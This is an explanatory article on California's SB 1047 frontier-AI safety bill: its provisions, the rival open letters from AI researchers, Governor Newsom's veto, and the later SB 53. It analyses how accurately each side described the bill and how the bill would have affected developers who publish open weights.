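# The AI scientists' letters over California's SB 1047, the governor's veto, and SB 53

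## What was SB 1047, and which AI scientists took sides?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on companies training the most expensive AI models. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill and Yann LeCun opposed it. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, a lighter law focused on transparency.

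The three men won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for breakthroughs that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing", according to ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples. The chatbots of 2024 were deep neural networks, and in practice so was any model that SB 1047 could have covered.

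### The people

Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, had also worked for years at Google. Bengio taught at the University of Montreal and was scientific director of Mila, the AI institute there. They were joined early by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, whose licences let authors share their work freely, also joined early. On 7 August 2024 the four sent the governor and the leaders of both houses a letter, referred to here as the professors' letter. In this *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) described the bill as "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Around the start of September, all four also signed a longer appeal, Russell,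 Yu, Hinton and colleagues' *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (2024), referred to here as the academics' letter.

LeCun was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta, which opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li also opposed it. She was co-director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute and had built ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which deep learning first proved effective. She published her objections in Fortune, and by then her own company, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to the same magazine (Fortune, 2024). Some of the money came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned hard against SB 1047, as TIME reported.

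Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online-course company Coursera, wrote against the bill through the summer. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the data company Databricks, is listed first on the September 2024 *Open Letter* (Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024), which asked Newsom to veto the bill. By the middle of that month, the letter had 228 names, including LeCun's.

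The bill's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, the centre of the AI industry. Bills in California also have sponsors, outside groups that promote them and often help draft them. His office named three in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation.

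### Training operations, open weights and fine-tuning

The bill's definitions depend on how much arithmetic goes into a model, and on what other people may later do with it.

A neural network's weights, or parameters, are its adjustable numbers. To train a language model, a computer has the model predict the next word in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Each repetition requires additions and multiplications, and their total, the number of training operations, is the usual rough measure of a model's size. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The smallest computing cluster the bill would have regulated had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about eleven and a half days.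 Real clusters run below their peak and would need longer.

In June 2024 no developer was known to have reached that amount. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing that month, estimated that the most advanced models had taken roughly a tenth of it. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told TIME that no existing system would qualify.

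A developer can keep a model's weights private or publish them. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private, so ChatGPT users sent their questions to OpenAI's computers. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, making them open-weight models that anyone with enough hardware could download, run and change. Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model and build on it, as many university researchers do. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

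Fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model, can take very little computing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used GPT-4 as an example. Leaked figures, which the committee's staff thought were in the right range though perhaps not reliable, put the model's training text at 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI told its customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training samples, or some 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of that text. A rule that covers only training with large amounts of computing will therefore miss most fine-tuning, including fine-tuning that makes a safe model less safe. The committee's staff acknowledged that nobody yet knew where to set the threshold.

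### What the final text required

The legislature amended Wiener's bill ten times before it reached Newsom. The description below covers only the final version, the enrolled text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

SB 1047 defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations of computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the two operation counts every year, but the statute fixed the dollar minimums and adjusted them only for inflation. If computing prices had fallen until 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, new models trained at that scale would not have been covered unless the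 legislature changed the law.

The duties all referred to critical harm, which the bill defined as mass casualties from the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of loss from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it; or other harms of similar severity. The definition excluded harm if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if it was one component of a larger system and had not materially contributed to the damage.

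Under SB 1047, a company planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations for spring 2026, at a cost of $150 million, would have had obligations before the run began. It would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by well-funded and patient attackers such as foreign intelligence services, and be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, under which a developer is at fault if it omits the precautions that a careful developer would take. One of the August amendments introduced this standard in place of "reasonable assurance".

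The protocol had to contain a testing procedure, an explanation of how the tests dealt with later modifications of the model, and the conditions under which the company would order a shutdown. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The legislature let the company decide which tests to run and what result would be too dangerous. A senior employee had to be responsible for compliance. The company would have published the protocol with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, and the attorney general could have demanded the full version.

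Critics called the bill's full shutdown provision a "kill switch". A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy or derivative that the developer controlled. It did not cover copies of open-weight models outside the developer's control, such as a copy of Meta's Llama on somebody else's computer. Before a shutdown, the developer also had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

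After training a model, the company would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not have released the model, or used it in-house except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. The company would not have needed state approval before a training run or release, but it would have had to answer for its judgement afterwards.

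Several duties then ran for as long as the model stayed in use:

- From 2026 an independent auditor had to examine the developer's compliance every year, and the developer had to publish the report with redactions.
- The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general, the first within 30 days of release.
- The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as theft of the weights, a failure of critical controls, or a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.
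- Employees could take concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner without retaliation. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers, and it applied even to models below the thresholds and to conduct that broke no law.

If the company published its weights and someone else fine-tuned the model, the legal duties depended on how many operations the fine-tuning used and how much it cost. Anyone who passed both thresholds became the developer of a new covered model, with the duties that came with it. A version fine-tuned for more than $10 million but with too few operations to pass the other threshold was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's duty of care extended to it. As the enrolled text was worded, a version fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. Nearly all fine-tuning in 2024 cost less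 than that. The original developer might still have been liable for harm involving such a version, because a court could have asked whether the original model had materially enabled the harm.

SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out computing clusters to find out who was buying enough capacity to train a covered model and whether the customer meant to do so, keep records for seven years, and be able to cut the customer off.

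The attorney general would have enforced the bill and could have sued for damages and court orders. A developer that broke the whistleblower rules in a way that also violated the state's Labor Code would have faced the civil penalty set in that code. Developers could have faced other civil penalties only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $15 million and then $45 million for the imagined company above. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how both compared with the practice of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

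The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models ("frontier" usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the day). The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one specialist each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the other two members. The bill barred members from holding a financial interest in any company the board regulated. The board's main power would have been to approve or block the thresholds, audit rules and guidance that the Government Operations Agency wrote.

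The last part of the bill, largely separate from its safety duties, proposed CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster that would give researchers and small companies access to machines only large firms could afford. The cluster would preferably be within the University of California. The bill called for a 14-member consortium to plan it, but even the planning depended on a later budget appropriation.

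### How the bill moved, and what came after

California's legislature has a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80. A bill starts in its author's house, where it normally waits 30 days for public comment. Policy committees then hear it, and if it costs the state money an appropriations committee does too. Each committee may pass, amend or stop it. The full house votes after the third reading, and an ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. The second house repeats the procedure, and the first house must agree to any changes. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. The legislature can override a veto within 60 days by a two-thirds vote of each house, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*.

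The action log in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records every vote on SB 1047. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote in May to nine in August, when the bill came back with the Assembly's changes. Both appropriations committees put it for a time on the "suspense file", where they hold bills with a cost to the state until a later hearing. The log has the Assembly floor vote as 48 to 16, but Senator Scott Wiener's office announced it that day as 49 to 15, perhaps because a member changed a vote afterwards. Overriding the governor's veto would have taken 54 Assembly votes, five or six more than the bill received, and the legislature did not override it.

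When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he named Li as one of the leaders of a group of experts that would advise on future rules. That group became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, and its final report is known as the California Report. Senator Scott Wiener followed SB 1047 with a new bill, SB 53, in 2025. Russell, who had written to Newsom in support of SB 1047, also supported SB 53, according to a press release from Wiener's office.

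| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 in the Senate |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee passes it, 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee passes it, 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee passes it, 5–0 |
| 21 May | Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee passes it, 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee passes it, 9–1 |
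| 7 August | Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell send the professors' letter; Assembly Appropriations Committee puts the bill on its suspense file |
| August | AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford publish a statement against the bill (the UC statement) |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee passes it with amendments, 11–3 |
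| 22 August | Assembly amends the text for the last time |
| 28 August | Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| Around 1 September | Academic supporters send the academics' letter |
| 9 September | The enrolled bill reaches Newsom |
| September | Stoica, LeCun and others sign the veto letter |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and announces the expert group |
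| 17 June 2025 | The working group publishes the California Report |
| 13 September 2025 | The legislature passes SB 53 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |

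## What did the rival letters argue, and were they right about the bill?

The researchers who wrote for and against SB 1047 disagreed about how likely AI models were to cause a catastrophe, what the bill required of developers, and how it would affect research that relies on open-weight models. Only the claims about what the bill required can be checked against its text, and opponents got more of those wrong. Li misdescribed the shutdown duty, the size threshold and how the bill treated small developers, but she was right that a company might be held responsible for what other people did with its model. Supporters understated the attorney general's powers. The opponents' best point was that large companies might stop publishing weights, and several supporters accepted much of it.

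### The arguments, July to September 2024

By mid-July 2024 Ng, LeCun and Li had all come out against the bill. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, an article for Fortune, that its opponents wanted the state to regulate how people use AI models, not the models themselves. The same model can help a student revise an essay or a swindler write to pensioners, and the company that trained it usually cannot tell what is happening on somebody else's computer. The person who builds a product on the model, or commits the fraud, does know, so on this view the law should bind that person. Ng told Goldman that he would welcome a ban on one harmful use, pornographic deepfakes made without the subject's consent. Wiener answered that other bills before the legislature dealt with such harms.

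Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which promote or publish open software and models, made the same point to Wiener with an analogy. They argued that the developer of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it, and that it is equally unreasonable to expect an open-source model to control its users. They supported the bill's aims, praised CalCompute and asked for amendments.

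In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* (Fortune, 6 August), Li (2024) warned that SB 1047 would hold the original developer liable when somebody misused a model, and that no developer could foresee every use, least of all "budding coders and entrepreneurs". She called the full shutdown requirement a "kill switch" and expected it to "devastate the open-source community", because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody else could delete. She also expected universities to suffer badly, because students learn by studying open-weight models and have little data or computing power of their own.

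Li also objected that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes and relied on an arbitrary threshold. Academic models fell below the threshold in 2024, but they would cross it if the country spent far more on public-sector AI, as she wanted. She favoured legislation in principle and offered to work with Wiener on a better bill, though she did not propose another way to deal with the disasters that SB 1047 listed.

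Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell dated their letter the next day. They did not mention Li, and were answering investors who had dismissed the bill's concerns as "science fiction scenarios". They conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought them "probable and significant enough" to justify testing, and saw a real possibility that some would emerge "within years, rather than decades". They also argued that the bill demanded little. It created no licences, let companies assess their own risks, and did not impose strict liability, under which companies would have to pay for a catastrophe even if they had been careful. They did not expect companies to leave California, because the bill applied wherever a developer had its headquarters and they thought no large one would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over safety tests. They wanted a state law because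 Congress was gridlocked.

One of their arguments was weak. They wrote that if the risks really were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But a company would have had to pay for protocols, records and audits however small the risk was, so even one that was certain its model was safe had a reason to object.

The UC statement, by AI researchers at California universities, came out in the same week. CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce, which was lobbying against the bill, published extracts. The signatories objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment" and called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". They expected companies to publish fewer open models for them to study, which would hurt their own research. They also complained that the "near-term carve outs for open-weight models"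 did not go far enough, so they knew that the bill gave open models some protection, which Li had not mentioned.

Bengio (2024) replied to Li in Fortune on 15 August with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. The magazine disclosed that Wiener's office had helped to arrange the article. Bengio wrote that developers had to be able to shut down only the models under their control, an exception meant to let open-source developers comply. He called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but did not regard it as an end in itself. He gave the example of a published model that people were using on a massive scale to generate sexual images of children. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but nobody could recall the model. The example shows how irreversible publication is, but not what SB 1047 would have prevented, because the bill's definition of critical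 harm did not name this crime and no model at the time was known to have reached the threshold.

Bengio also wrote that society could not let corporations "grade their own homework", shortly after praising the bill for relying on developers' self-assessments. The bill's final text required a yearly outside audit, but this only partly resolved the tension because companies would still have chosen their own tests.

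Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded an AI company, answered Li point by point in an open letter. He wrote that the bill required developers only to take reasonable precautions against a short list of disasters, not to predict every use of their models. As he understood the latest version, the shutdown requirement did not apply to open models no longer in the developer's control. Li had said the bill would hurt "little tech", and he replied that a company able to spend $100 million on one training run was not little. He asked what she would do instead about weapons of mass destruction and large cyberattacks.

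Marcus also signed the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* around the start of September. It made a more modest claim about risk than the four professors had. Its signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about which dangers mattered most, and said only that there was "a chance" of increasingly dangerous systems in the next few years. Their main argument was economic. They thought the cost of harm from a product should fall on whoever could best have prevented it. They also thought voluntary promises were not enough, because a company that spends time on precautions loses ground to one that does not.

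They also answered the argument that the law should regulate applications. If a terrorist uses a model to attack a power grid, they asked, "what is the 'application'?" In such a case the state has no hospital or bank to regulate, only a criminal who ignores the law and a developer who could have tested the model first. The word-processor analogy also fails in such cases. A word processor gives a blackmailer nothing he could not get from a pen, and SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The analogy does hold for control, since neither the maker of a word processor nor the publisher of a model's weights can watch what users do.

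In September, opponents urged Newsom to veto the bill in a much shorter *Open Letter*. Its signatories said that they favoured regulation "grounded in evidence", but that SB 1047 did not meet that standard and would stifle open-source development. They did not cite a provision of the bill. Their main warning, of "a downstream chilling effect not only on AI investment and expansion", repeats almost word for word an open letter that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released that summer and that Goldman quoted in July.

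Some signatories added their own reasons. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, wrote that the bill would "kill open-source development of models", which AI safety research needs. Surya Ganguli of Stanford asked the governor to "regulate use cases" and not to frighten people out of releasing open models.

### How likely was a catastrophe?

Neither side estimated how likely the risks were. The professors relied on their standing as "some of the experts who understand these systems most", and the UC signatories replied, in effect, that nobody had a sound method for making such forecasts. Both could be right, since a risk without a track record is hard to estimate but may still be large. In practice, the two sides disagreed about whether the state should require safety tests before scientists had agreed on what the tests measured.

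Supporters pointed to companies' existing promises and tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to assess whether their models had crossed them, and in the extreme not to release a model they could not make safe enough. The academics thought companies could hardly claim that the science was too young for evaluations they had already promised to perform. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had backed the bill, made a similar point about tests that companies were doing under President Biden's executive order, which a later administration could rescind.

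The promises show that companies could run tests, but they do not settle whether the results meant anything, which the UC signatories disputed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a position between the two sides. He said in June that regulation of this kind was premature and that the industry should first agree on a "responsible scaling policy", meaning a company's own rules for adding safeguards as its models grow more capable.

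How much the state of the science mattered depended on the legal standard, which became easier to meet as the bill was amended. In the original version, a developer could avoid most of the duties only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had hazardous capabilities, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. An amendment changed this to "reasonable assurance". In June an Assembly committee dropped the exemption, according to the California Assembly analysis, but "reasonable assurance" stayed in the bill. A July summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) lists a written protocol giving reasonable assurance among the duties before training. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face complained that the bill defined the phrase only by saying it did "not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

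A company cannot easily give assurance based on tests that nobody has validated, so the UC signatories had a serious objection to the bill as it then stood. The August change to a reasonable care standard weakened that objection, because a developer could then cite the immaturity of the tests in its defence.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, criticised the new standard in a message attached to the veto letter. He argued that companies would copy one another to protect themselves, since trying a new safety method would be a legal risk, and that safety research would stagnate. But when courts compared a developer's protocol with others, the bill had them ask whether it was "inferior, comparable, or superior", so a better method would have counted in the company's favour. The new method would still have had to look better to a judge, perhaps years later and after a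 disaster.

### What the text required when each claim was made

Critics and supporters were sometimes describing different drafts. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists versions dated 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, the last of which became the enrolled bill. In August CalChamber still said the bill's proposed regulator would be in the Department of Technology, although Goldman had reported in July that it would be in the Government Operations Agency.

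| Text | Date in 2024 | Version in force |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' case in Goldman's article | 15 July | 3 July |
| Li's essay | 6 August | 3 July |
| Professors' letter | 7 August | 3 July |
| UC statement | Same week | 3 July |
| Bengio's reply to Li | 15 August | 3 July; a committee approved amendments that day |
| Marcus's letter to Li | After 7 August | Probably 3 July |
| Academics' letter | Around 1 September | 22 August |
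| Veto letter | September | 22 August |

**Full shutdown.** Li wrote that the bill's shutdown requirement would make programmers fear the deletion of models they had downloaded. The enrolled bill limited full shutdown to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", which excluded the downloaded copies. That limit was probably there when Li wrote. Bengio described it as part of the bill four days before the next version appeared, though he might have known what the amendments would contain, given the help from Wiener's office. The detailed complaints that Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent Wiener two days after Li's essay also suggest the limit was already there. They did not mention shutdown, though the three had more to fear than most from a remote off-switch for open models.

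A small part of her worry was justified, because the bill would have required companies that rented out computing clusters to be able to cut off their largest customers. A research group training a covered model on rented machines could have lost access to them, though it would have kept the model's weights.

Li was right that a company could have been liable when a stranger misused its model, but she left out the two most important limits. The central duties applied only to developers of covered models, and they concerned critical harms, which excluded ordinary misuse such as fraud or harassment. The company could have been liable only if it had neglected its precautions. In the July text, that meant failing to give reasonable assurance, a heavier burden than the reasonable care required by the final text.

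Supporters oversimplified in the other direction. In July Wiener insisted that the attorney general could sue only if a developer had skipped its safety work "and if a catastrophe then occurs". In the academics' letter the signatories gave four conditions that all had to hold before a developer was financially responsible:

- The model caused or materially enabled a critical harm.
- The model exceeded both the cost threshold and the computing threshold.
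- A search engine, a weaker model or public information could not have served the criminal just as well.
- The developer had failed to take reasonable care.

The enrolled text was looser. The attorney general could have asked a court for an order against any violation, even before anyone suffered harm. Civil penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat, but the bill set no minimum loss. If a company had neglected its security measures and thieves had stolen its model and used it to cheat pensioners out of $2 million, the company could have faced a penalty, even though the loss was far from a critical harm. The academics' third condition also went beyond the bill's wording, which excluded publicly available information but did not mention weaker models. A court might have reached the same result by asking whether the covered model had enabled the harm.

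The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that the attorney general could get fines only after a critical harm, and court orders otherwise. He was right about the court orders, but he too described the fines more narrowly than the enrolled text did.

Li wrote that the bill regulated models that used a certain amount of computing power "or cost $100 million to train". A model had to meet both tests, and the definition that the law firm Orrick (2024) quoted on 19 July shows that this was already so in the version Li criticised. If computing prices had fallen enough for a university to buy 10^26 operations for $20 million, the university would have had to comply under her reading but not under the actual definition.

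Her charge that the threshold was arbitrary is harder to dismiss. Training cost is a rough guide to how capable a model is, and nobody on either side claimed that danger begins at 10^26 operations. Supporters defended the number as a way to exempt everyone except the largest companies, and it would have done that well regardless of how well it measured danger.

The bill's duties applied to a "person", which the enrolled text defined as an individual, a company or "any other nongovernmental organization". A government laboratory therefore seems to have been exempt, and a court might have had to decide whether a state university was too. Stanford, a private university, would have been covered if it had ever trained a large enough model. William Wang of UC Santa Barbara, who signed the veto letter, told Newsom that the bill would divert resources from teaching and research on University of California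 campuses. No provision took money from the University of California, and if it had hosted the CalCompute cluster, it could have accepted private donations for it.

Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, signed the veto letter and wrote that his company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. Moving would have achieved little, because the enrolled text defined developers by the training they performed and did not mention where their offices were.

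### A startup that spends $2 million on fine-tuning

A startup might spend $2 million on computing to fine-tune an open-weight model for medical records, then sell the result to clinics. SB 1047 would not have applied if the startup had used any model known in the summer of 2024, because the original model was too small to be a covered model.

If the startup had begun with a later model that did exceed the thresholds, it would have become a developer only by spending more than $10 million and using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A model that costs $100 million and takes 10^26 operations costs one dollar per 10^18 operations. At that price, the startup's $2 million would buy 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of what the bill required. So the startup would not have become a developer even if the bill had counted only operations.

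The bill would not have required the startup to have a safety protocol, an audit, a shutdown capability or a statement of compliance. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which supporters circulated in August, states that whoever fine-tunes a model for less than $10 million "has no obligations under the bill". The original developer could not have used a licence to pass its own liability to the startup, because the bill would have voided any such term. If the medical product harmed a patient, ordinary law would still have applied.

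The position of the original developer is less clear. On a literal reading of the enrolled text, the startup's version cost too little to be a derivative, although the supporters' summary describes a derivative as any copy or modified version. But the enrolled text also counted a copy "combined with other software" as a derivative, and the startup's product might fit that description. Even if it did not, the bill would have required the developer to explain, before training began, how its tests dealt with post-training modifications, a term that covered the removal of safeguards and fine-tuning at any price.

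Li's "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would therefore have had no duties under the bill, but they might still have been affected if a company had decided not to publish a model they wanted to build on.

### A company that publishes a $150 million model

Under SB 1047, a company that spent $150 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations could have published the weights unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It would have had to do the same preparatory work as a company that kept its weights private.

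The duties would have weighed more heavily on a company that published its model's weights. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block customers and fix weaknesses after release, but one that publishes the weights has to take nearly all its precautions beforehand. The bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the duty of care would have extended to every downloaded copy. The tests would have had to account for people removing the safeguards. If something went wrong, a court would have compared the company with developers of similarly powerful models, most of whom might keep their weights private and monitor their users.

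The company could also have found it difficult to end its obligations. It would have had to send the attorney general a statement every year for as long as the model remained available to the public, and keep its test records for five years after that. An owner can withdraw a private model, but published weights may circulate indefinitely.

The bill capped civil penalties but not damages, and the attorney general could have sought both damages and punitive damages. Financial harm counted as critical only if it reached $500 million. A developer could not have avoided liability through a licence term that made users responsible, because the bill made such terms void.

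### Would companies have stopped publishing weights?

Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at the chipmaker NVIDIA who signed the veto letter, predicted that the bill would make it "far too risky" for large organisations to publish the models the open community depends on. Supporters did not deny that it could discourage some releases. Bengio wrote that, for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise". The academics expected liability to deter companies from publishing where the risks were "real and unreasonable", and said it would not be a bad thing if developers thought harder before a release. By September the two sides disagreed about which releases the bill would stop and whether stopping them would be a good thing.

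The academics argued that liability would deter only dangerous releases. If it made a company decide against a release, they wrote, "that could only be because the developer itself believes the risk" was too high. This is too strong, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a company expects to gain $8 million in reputation and recruitment by publishing a model's weights, and outside researchers and startups would gain $200 million. The company sees a 2 percent chance that somebody uses the model to cause $1 billion of damage. It believes it has been careful, but thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a court would disagree. Its expected liability is therefore half of 2 percent of $1 billion, or $10 million. That exceeds its $8 million gain, so it keeps the weights private, even though the expected damage to everybody is $20 million and the total benefit would be $208 million.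 The company decides against release because it would carry much of the risk and receive little of the benefit, not because it considers the model too dangerous.

Without liability, companies make the opposite mistake, because they have no financial reason to hold back a model that is likely to cause great damage. The academics could also reply that AI developers could already be sued under ordinary negligence law. They made that point themselves to show that SB 1047 was nothing unusual, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that the bill would change how companies behave. The bill added a public prosecutor with the power to sue, a written protocol that a court could hold against the company, and a ban on shifting liability by contract. Those additions could plausibly have led a cautious legal department to advise against publication.

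None of the letters contains an estimate of how many releases the bill would have prevented. It would have affected only models larger than any known in mid-2024. Students could have kept using every model already published and any later one below the threshold, so Li's phrase, a "death knell" for academic AI, was an exaggeration. Gonzalez's concern for safety research was narrower and more plausible. Researchers trying to understand the most capable models want to examine their weights, and the academics, many of whom used open models daily, agreed that open models make certain kinds of research easier.

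Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, raised a related problem that the supporters' letters did not address. He agreed with the bill's aim of making developers more accountable, but told Goldman that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also trained large models, and that regulators relied on their work to understand the technology. The enrolled text did not exempt nonprofit organisations. A charity that raised enough money to train a covered model and publish it for science would have needed an auditor every year and faced the same damages as Meta.

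## Who signed the letters, and for whom could they speak?

The letters show that AI researchers disagreed about SB 1047, but not how the whole field divided, because people chose whether to sign and none of the lists records who declined. Supporters got more professors to sign, while most signers of the opponents' veto letter were founders or employees of technology companies. Both camps still claimed that the scientists were on their side, and each accused the other of serving its funders.

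### The two open letters to Newsom

A copy of the academics' letter from 6 January 2026 lists 81 names, 29 of them professors. Judging by the titles they gave, 15 of the professors worked in computer science, AI or electrical engineering and five in law. The other nine gave fields such as physics, philosophy and mathematics, or no field. Doctoral students were the largest group, at 37. Across all ranks, 45 of the 81 had titles in computer science, machine learning or electrical engineering.

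Twenty-eight of the signatories were from Berkeley. Several signatories worked at centres that study the dangers of AI, including Mark Nitzberg, executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Paul Edwards, co-director of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. They had thought about catastrophic risk for longer than most computer scientists had. But people who already worry about catastrophe are more likely to choose such work, so their signatures are weak evidence of what researchers in other branches of AI thought.

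The veto letter (*Open Letter*) has 228 entries in a copy from 8 April 2026, but four people appear twice, so it has 224 signatories. The organisers last updated the list on 16 September 2024 (the page gives the year as 2023, evidently a mistake). Visitors could add their names through a form, and some signatories described themselves only as "Concerned Citizen", "Self" or "Retired".

| Signatories, by the title they gave | Academics' letter | Veto letter |
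|---|---|---|
| Professors | 29 | 9 |
| Other university staff | 8 | 4 |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 7 | 0 |
| Students | 37 | 8 |
| Company founders and senior executives | 0 | About 90 |
| Investors | 0 | About 18 |
| Staff of policy and advocacy groups | 0 | About 14 |
| Others, mostly engineers and other company employees | 0 | About 80 |
| Total | 81 | 224 |

Three of the investors who signed were from Andreessen Horowitz or its cryptocurrency arm. Five signatories worked for the Abundance Institute, a policy group, and seven for Black Forest Labs, an AI company.

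Nine professors signed the letter opposing the bill and 29 signed the one supporting it, but the supporters' letter was written for university researchers, while anybody could sign the opponents'. Each letter had six signers who were professors at Californian universities. At Berkeley, Russell, Bin Yu, Hany Farid and AnnaLee Saxenian signed for the bill, and Stoica, Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia signed against it.

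The UC statement probably breaks that tie in the opponents' favour. According to CalChamber, faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students signed it at the seven University of California campuses, but only postdoctoral researchers and graduate students signed at USC and Stanford. CalChamber didn't say how many people signed. If at least one of the professors had not also signed the veto letter, opponents outnumbered supporters among the Californian professors on these lists.

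Supporters' totals also overlap, because the four "senior artificial intelligence technical and policy researchers" who signed the professors' letter, including Bengio, signed the academics' letter too. Hinton signed a third letter as a former Google employee.

### The employees' letter

That third letter appeared on 9 September 2024, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed it. The signatories wrote that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards.

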